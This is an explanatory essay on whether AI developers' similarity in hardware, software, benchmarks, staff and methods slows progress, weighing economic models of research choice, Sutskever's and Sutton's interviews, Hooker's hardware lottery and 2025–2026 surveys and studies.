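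Chips and software influence developers' methods more than their models' answers. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay about the Klinger study, explains that graphics chips made for computer games happened to suit deep learning. Once deep learning was ahead, companies invested in more chips, software and training for it, which extended its lead. The two most popular programming tools for AI, TensorFlow and PyTorch, came from Google and Facebook. A researcher whose idea runs badly on these chips and tools has to write more code and wait longer for results. But developers don't all use the same hardware. Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic leases some of them.

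People carry methods from one organisation to another. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* points out that much of the know-how in deep learning isn't written down, so a company may have to hire people who have it. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and brought their experience of training large models. Brookings also reports that industry hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. These figures show a shift from universities to companies, but they don't measure how often people move between competing companies or how much the companies' methods change as a result.

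Benchmarks give developers the same targets. Singer and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that a high place on a leaderboard brings publicity, investors and recruits, and that nearly all leaderboards rank single models. A company that built a team of different models would find it harder to advertise its success. Scaling laws add to the pressure because making one model larger and training it on more data is a proven way to improve it. The argument about incentives is persuasive, but Singer and Garzino Demo don't measure how many projects developers have dropped because of them.

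Training a model on a competitor's outputs can copy the competitor's behaviour directly. Some developers do this openly, as Thinking Machines did when it used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Others may do it by accident, because people post chatbots' answers on the web and developers then collect those pages as training data. Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic data and shared data sources as possible reasons why different models sound alike, but say the exact causes are unclear because companies keep their training secret.

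## Whether similarity slows progress

The best-known argument that AI developers have become too alike comes from Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who in 2024 predicted the end of pretraining. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published in November 2025, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research, in which people tried many ideas, and the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies liked scaling because spending on more data and compute would reliably give a better model, while spending on researchers might produce nothing new. So "everyone started to do the same thing", he said, and there were now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

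Sutskever thinks that testing a new idea takes some compute but not the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used more than 64 chips, which he compares to about two of today's. Patel objected that people adopted the Transformer only after it had kept working at increasingly large scales, and that a company with 50 ideas and little compute wouldn't know which one to pursue. Gundlach's experiments support this objection, since the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute.

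Sutskever stands to gain from the argument. He runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he says takes a different technical approach from its rivals, and SSI looks like a better investment if those rivals have run out of ideas. He also declined to describe his own main idea, so outsiders can't judge whether the rest of the field has overlooked it. His account of the incentives doesn't depend on SSI, though. Hooker had made a similar point in 2024, writing that for people in industry, proposing a bigger model is less risky than proposing a new technique and fits more easily into quarterly planning.

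### Repeated experiments and untried ideas

Companies that build similar models probably run many of the same experiments, and they keep most of the results secret. If five companies each test the same 100 ideas, 400 of the 500 tests are duplicates. Most research compute goes into development rather than final training runs, so the waste could be large.

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models this problem with two firms and two projects. One project is risky and may be a dead end, while the other is safe but less valuable. Only the first firm to succeed at a project earns anything from it. A firm that finds the risky project is a dead end switches to the safe one without telling anyone, because it is more likely to finish first if its rival keeps working on the risky one. The rival may then repeat the failed research.

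Secrecy can also make firms give up too soon. Suppose a company thinks a risky method has a 60% chance of working, and that if it works, there is a 50% chance its rival would have succeeded by now. The rival has announced nothing. This silence was 50% likely if the method works and certain if it doesn't, so the company should lower its estimate to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 43%. If the method, when it works, is worth twice as much as a safe alternative, it was the better choice at 60% but isn't at 43%. The company may therefore abandon a method that works. In Akcigit and Liu's model, firms that shared their findings would avoid both mistakes.

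They contrast this with the Polymath Project, in which 27 mathematicians used a blog to work together on an unsolved problem. Everyone could see which attempts had failed, and the group solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days.

Companies have less reason for secrecy in AI than in the model, because the second company to reach a capability can still sell it. Researchers who change jobs also take their knowledge of failed experiments with them. But successes are public in the model, while OpenAI and Anthropic reveal little about how their systems work, so rivals may have to rediscover successes as well as failures. Some repetition is useful, because a result that appears in only one company's tests may be a fluke. Since companies don't publish their failed experiments, outsiders can't tell how much of the work is wasted.

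A field of similar developers may also leave good ideas untried. Suppose five developers each pursue an independent idea with a 20% chance of success. All five fail with a probability of 0.8^5, or 33%, so at least one succeeds 67% of the time. If they all pursue the same idea, and it works either for everyone or for no one, the chance of any success is 20%. The average number of successes is one in both cases, but variety makes it more likely that at least one developer succeeds, and the others can then copy the idea. Real ideas are seldom fully independent, which reduces the benefit of variety. For example, five new network designs might all fail for lack of the same kind of data.

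### Chips and software that favour the current method

Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is deep learning. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the algorithms it needed, including backpropagation, which works out how each parameter should change. But neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and the ordinary processors of the time did this badly because they handled instructions one after another and had to keep fetching data from memory. The main programming languages for AI, LISP and Prolog, suited a rival approach that represented knowledge as logical rules.

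Deep learning became practical when researchers began to use graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Specialised chips now favour deep learning and may hold back its alternatives. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that most AI researchers use. Suppose a new method needs half as many operations as a Transformer, but current chips perform them at a tenth of the speed. The method would take five times as long and would look worse in nearly every test. A company could design a chip for it, but Hooker estimated that developing a new chip takes $30–80 million and two to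 three years. Few companies would commit to that before they knew the method was good.

The history of deep learning is weaker evidence that similarity slows progress than it first appears, because a shortage of compute also contributed to the long delay. Even if every AI researcher in 1990 had believed in neural networks, the computers available then couldn't have trained a modern one. Hooker acknowledges that it's hard to know how an idea would have done with different hardware.

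*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that the hardware lottery can also speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that existing chips run well, as happened after AlexNet. It names text diffusion as a method the lottery may have held back, but that example has become less convincing because standard models matched diffusion models in later experiments. Current chips also allow some departures from the Transformer. For example, Moonshot uses its delta attention in most layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model of early December 2026.

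### Why competing companies choose similar projects

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) explains why competition may not produce enough variety, even though a company should be able to profit by being different if untried ideas are valuable. In the paper's simplest example, two researchers choose between two problems. A researcher working alone solves either problem with a probability of 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with a probability of 1/2. Suppose the problems are worth 2 and 1.

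If the researchers split up, the expected value of their work is 3/8 × 2 + 3/8 × 1, or 1.125. If both choose the more valuable problem, it is 1/2 × 2, or 1. Splitting up is better overall, but neither researcher wants the smaller problem, because it offers an expected reward of 0.375, while joining the other researcher offers half of 1, or 0.5. Part of that 0.5 is a reward that the other researcher would otherwise have won, so the one who joins gains more than the world does.

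In a larger version of their model with many problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best division of researchers could be worth about 20% more than the competitive one. They think the loss could be far greater when researchers can move on to new problems after each success. Their key assumption is that the supply of researchers is fixed, so crowding in one area leaves another short. AI companies can hire and train more people, but in the short run the supply of experienced researchers and chips is close to fixed.

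Hopenhayn and Squintani's model covers the choice of problems and leaves out the choice between approaches to one problem. It is therefore better at explaining why many companies would build coding assistants than why they would all use Transformers. It also implies that competitors solve the most attractive problems too early. Crowding could speed up progress in programming, where AI companies compete hardest, and slow it in areas that few of them work on. Measures based on programming tasks would then overstate the field's overall pace.

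In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that firms concentrate on what sells now and develop too few alternatives for when conditions change. His key assumption is that each invention is soon replaced by a better one. A firm that improves an alternative technology today may therefore lose its market to a rival's newer version before there is any demand for the technology. In AI, this risk would discourage companies from developing a replacement for the Transformer that would pay off only if the Transformer reached a limit. Acemoglu finds that researchers with unusual interests or beliefs partly correct the problem, because they work on alternatives even when other work would be more profitable.

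In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) reach a related result that doesn't depend on duplicated work. They assume that researchers can switch projects freely, and find that firms still race towards easy projects when harder ones would be more valuable. Patents and prizes may not help, because an effective policy would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't.

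Sutskever told Patel that competitors also have a reason to differ, since an agent that sees others trying one approach may do better with another. Hopenhayn and Squintani's model includes this effect. In it, each researcher's expected share falls as more of them crowd into a problem, and eventually some go elsewhere, but too few do.

### What developers gain from working alike

Building similar models leads developers to repeat failed experiments, but it also lets them quickly test and adopt one another's ideas. Z.ai and Moonshot both adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, for example. Suppose each of five companies finds one improvement a year that cuts the compute needed for a given result by a fifth. If all five improvements work in everyone's models, each company could end the year needing 0.8^5, or 33%, of the compute it needed before. If the companies' designs were so different that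 no improvement transferred, each would still need 80%. The real gain from similarity is smaller because companies keep some improvements secret and some improvements overlap.

Shared tools have the same advantage. When thousands of developers use one programming library, its makers can justify spending more on it, and a researcher who moves to another company can start work without learning a new system.

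Developers may also concentrate on one approach because it is the best available. Suppose the leading idea has a 70% chance of being sound, and each of the five developers independently has a 30% chance of making it work if it is sound. More developers then improve the odds even when they all work on the same idea. The table shows the chance that at least one succeeds.

| How the five developers divide | Each alternative has a 20% chance of being sound | Each alternative has a 70% chance of being sound |
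|---|---|---|
| All on the leading idea | 58% | 58% |
| Four on the leading idea, one on an alternative | 56% | 63% |
| Each on a different idea | 38% | 69% |

If the alternatives are much less promising, concentrating on the main method is the right choice, and spreading out completely does a lot of harm. But moving just one developer to an alternative loses only two percentage points, so a field can keep working on other methods without giving up its main one.

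*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to think that the leading approach is much better than the alternatives. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a task. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Search and learning from self-play later succeeded in Go, and statistical methods won in speech recognition. Building in human knowledge helped in the short run but eventually held researchers back. On this view, a field that divides its effort among many specialised methods wastes much of it.

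Sutton's examples also show the danger of following the majority. Most computer-chess researchers worked on methods based on human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when search won. If all of them had worked on those methods, search would have succeeded later. His history is a good argument for methods that scale, but it gives little reason to assume that today's dominant method is the right one.

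Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake large language models. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he said that the field was "subject to bandwagons and fashions". He conceded that language models use massive computation, but they also depend on the human knowledge in their training text. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for a system that learns from experience. Developers have since taken that route by adding more reinforcement learning after pretraining, though Sutton wants systems that keep learning while people use them.

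The shared approach has also overcome problems that critics considered fundamental. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) says that "Homogeneity kills research" and argues that language models may be stuck at a local optimum, a design that small changes can't improve much further. One reason it gives is that errors build up as a model writes. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, a 10,000-token answer would have less than a 0.01% chance of being correct. Yet reasoning models now solve hard problems with answers of that length, partly because they can correct earlier mistakes.

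By 2026, models built in this way were resolving major open problems in mathematics. Besides the proofs about fluids and quantum computers, Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced in a single batch, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size, and much of the theory of algorithms relies on it.

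These results are strong evidence that the shared approach was still producing progress in 2025. They are much weaker evidence that similarity does no harm, because other methods might have produced the same proofs sooner or with less compute. The two companies' candidate refutations of one hypothesis could support either side, since they may be duplicated work or a useful check on a surprising result.

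### What AI researchers expected in 2025

A March 2025 report on the future of AI by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, includes a chapter on the diversity of research approaches (AAAI, 2025). In the accompanying survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% saw an important role for symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, in any system that approached human-like reasoning.

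The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. So only about 90 respondents saw the subject from inside a company. Academics may be less influenced by the companies' commercial interests, but they also have less experience with the largest models.

Respondents judged whether current approaches would be enough, and a researcher could answer no and still think that scaling was the fastest way forward for now. The survey also came before most of the gains from reinforcement learning, which some respondents might count as scaling and others as the kind of new method they thought necessary. The 76% figure is good evidence that many researchers wanted other approaches in early 2025, but it can't show that the lack of them had slowed anyone down.

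### Companies that try other methods

SSI is the clearest example of investors funding a different approach. By November 2025 it had raised $3 billion, at one point at a valuation of $32 billion, and had turned down an offer from Meta. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their research compute among many projects and products, so the gap is smaller than it looks. He said that SSI had made good progress over the past year but gave no results. He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, so the lack of a product after a year or two is weak evidence against the approach.

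Several other well-known researchers have left large companies to try other approaches. Yann LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. These learn to predict how a situation will change, rather than which word comes next. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from experience, as Sutton recommends. Inception raised $50 million in November 2025 for diffusion language models and already sells one. Its main advantage is speed, since it can produce many tokens at once.

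The strongest public models of late 2026 still come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all are language models. This could be because the alternatives are worse, or because they are good but need more time or money. The new companies do show that investors will fund unusual ideas, which counts against the claim that competition eliminates variety altogether.

A single success could also change the whole field quickly. Sutskever observes that when one company has made an advance, others have hurried to produce something similar. Even if a developer kept its new method secret, others would learn that a different approach could work. Similarity would then have delayed progress only until that first success, though nobody knows how long that would take.

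### Whether any study has measured the effect

No study has measured how much faster or slower AI would progress if its developers were less alike. Estimates of the returns to research effort include any harm from similarity, but they can't separate it from other reasons why ideas get harder to find.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Evans, 2026) is the closest attempt to answer this question. It concludes that breakthroughs depend on "diverse attention, which collective concentration can deplete". The paper identifies three breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet, the Transformer and large language models. Each one increased the number of ideas the field could support, but researchers then exhausted those ideas faster than after the previous breakthrough. Evans argues that researchers who share a paradigm explore fewer directions than their number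 suggests, and calls for institutions that protect a variety of approaches.

Exhausting ideas faster doesn't necessarily slow progress. If a breakthrough makes 1,000 good ideas possible, a large group that finds them all in three years has advanced faster than a small group that takes ten. Concentration does harm if the large group then takes longer to find the next breakthrough. Three breakthroughs have only two intervals between them, too few to show whether the waits are getting longer. Evans cites an estimate that productivity across research as a whole halved about every 13 years before language models recently raised it. A decline within AI therefore doesn't by itself show that concentration is the cause.

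The question will become more important as AI does more of the research. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared ideas generated by AI agents with papers by people in the same research areas. On a measure of how much the ideas differed from one another, the agents scored 0.554, which was 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for people. Comparing ideas from different language models raised the agents' score only to 0.570, about a third of the way to the human level, so a company that uses several models to generate ideas would recover only part of the missing variety. These scores don't show how many of the ideas would have worked.

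Researchers could use AI agents to test directly whether similarity slows progress. They could give many groups of agents the same problems and the same amount of compute, start some groups with one method and others with several, and let every agent copy whatever succeeds. They could then see which groups reach a target first, and repeat the experiment with easier and harder problems. The experiment wouldn't reproduce the investors, chips and secrecy of the real industry, but it would show when the benefit of trying different ideas outweighs the benefit of sharing one.
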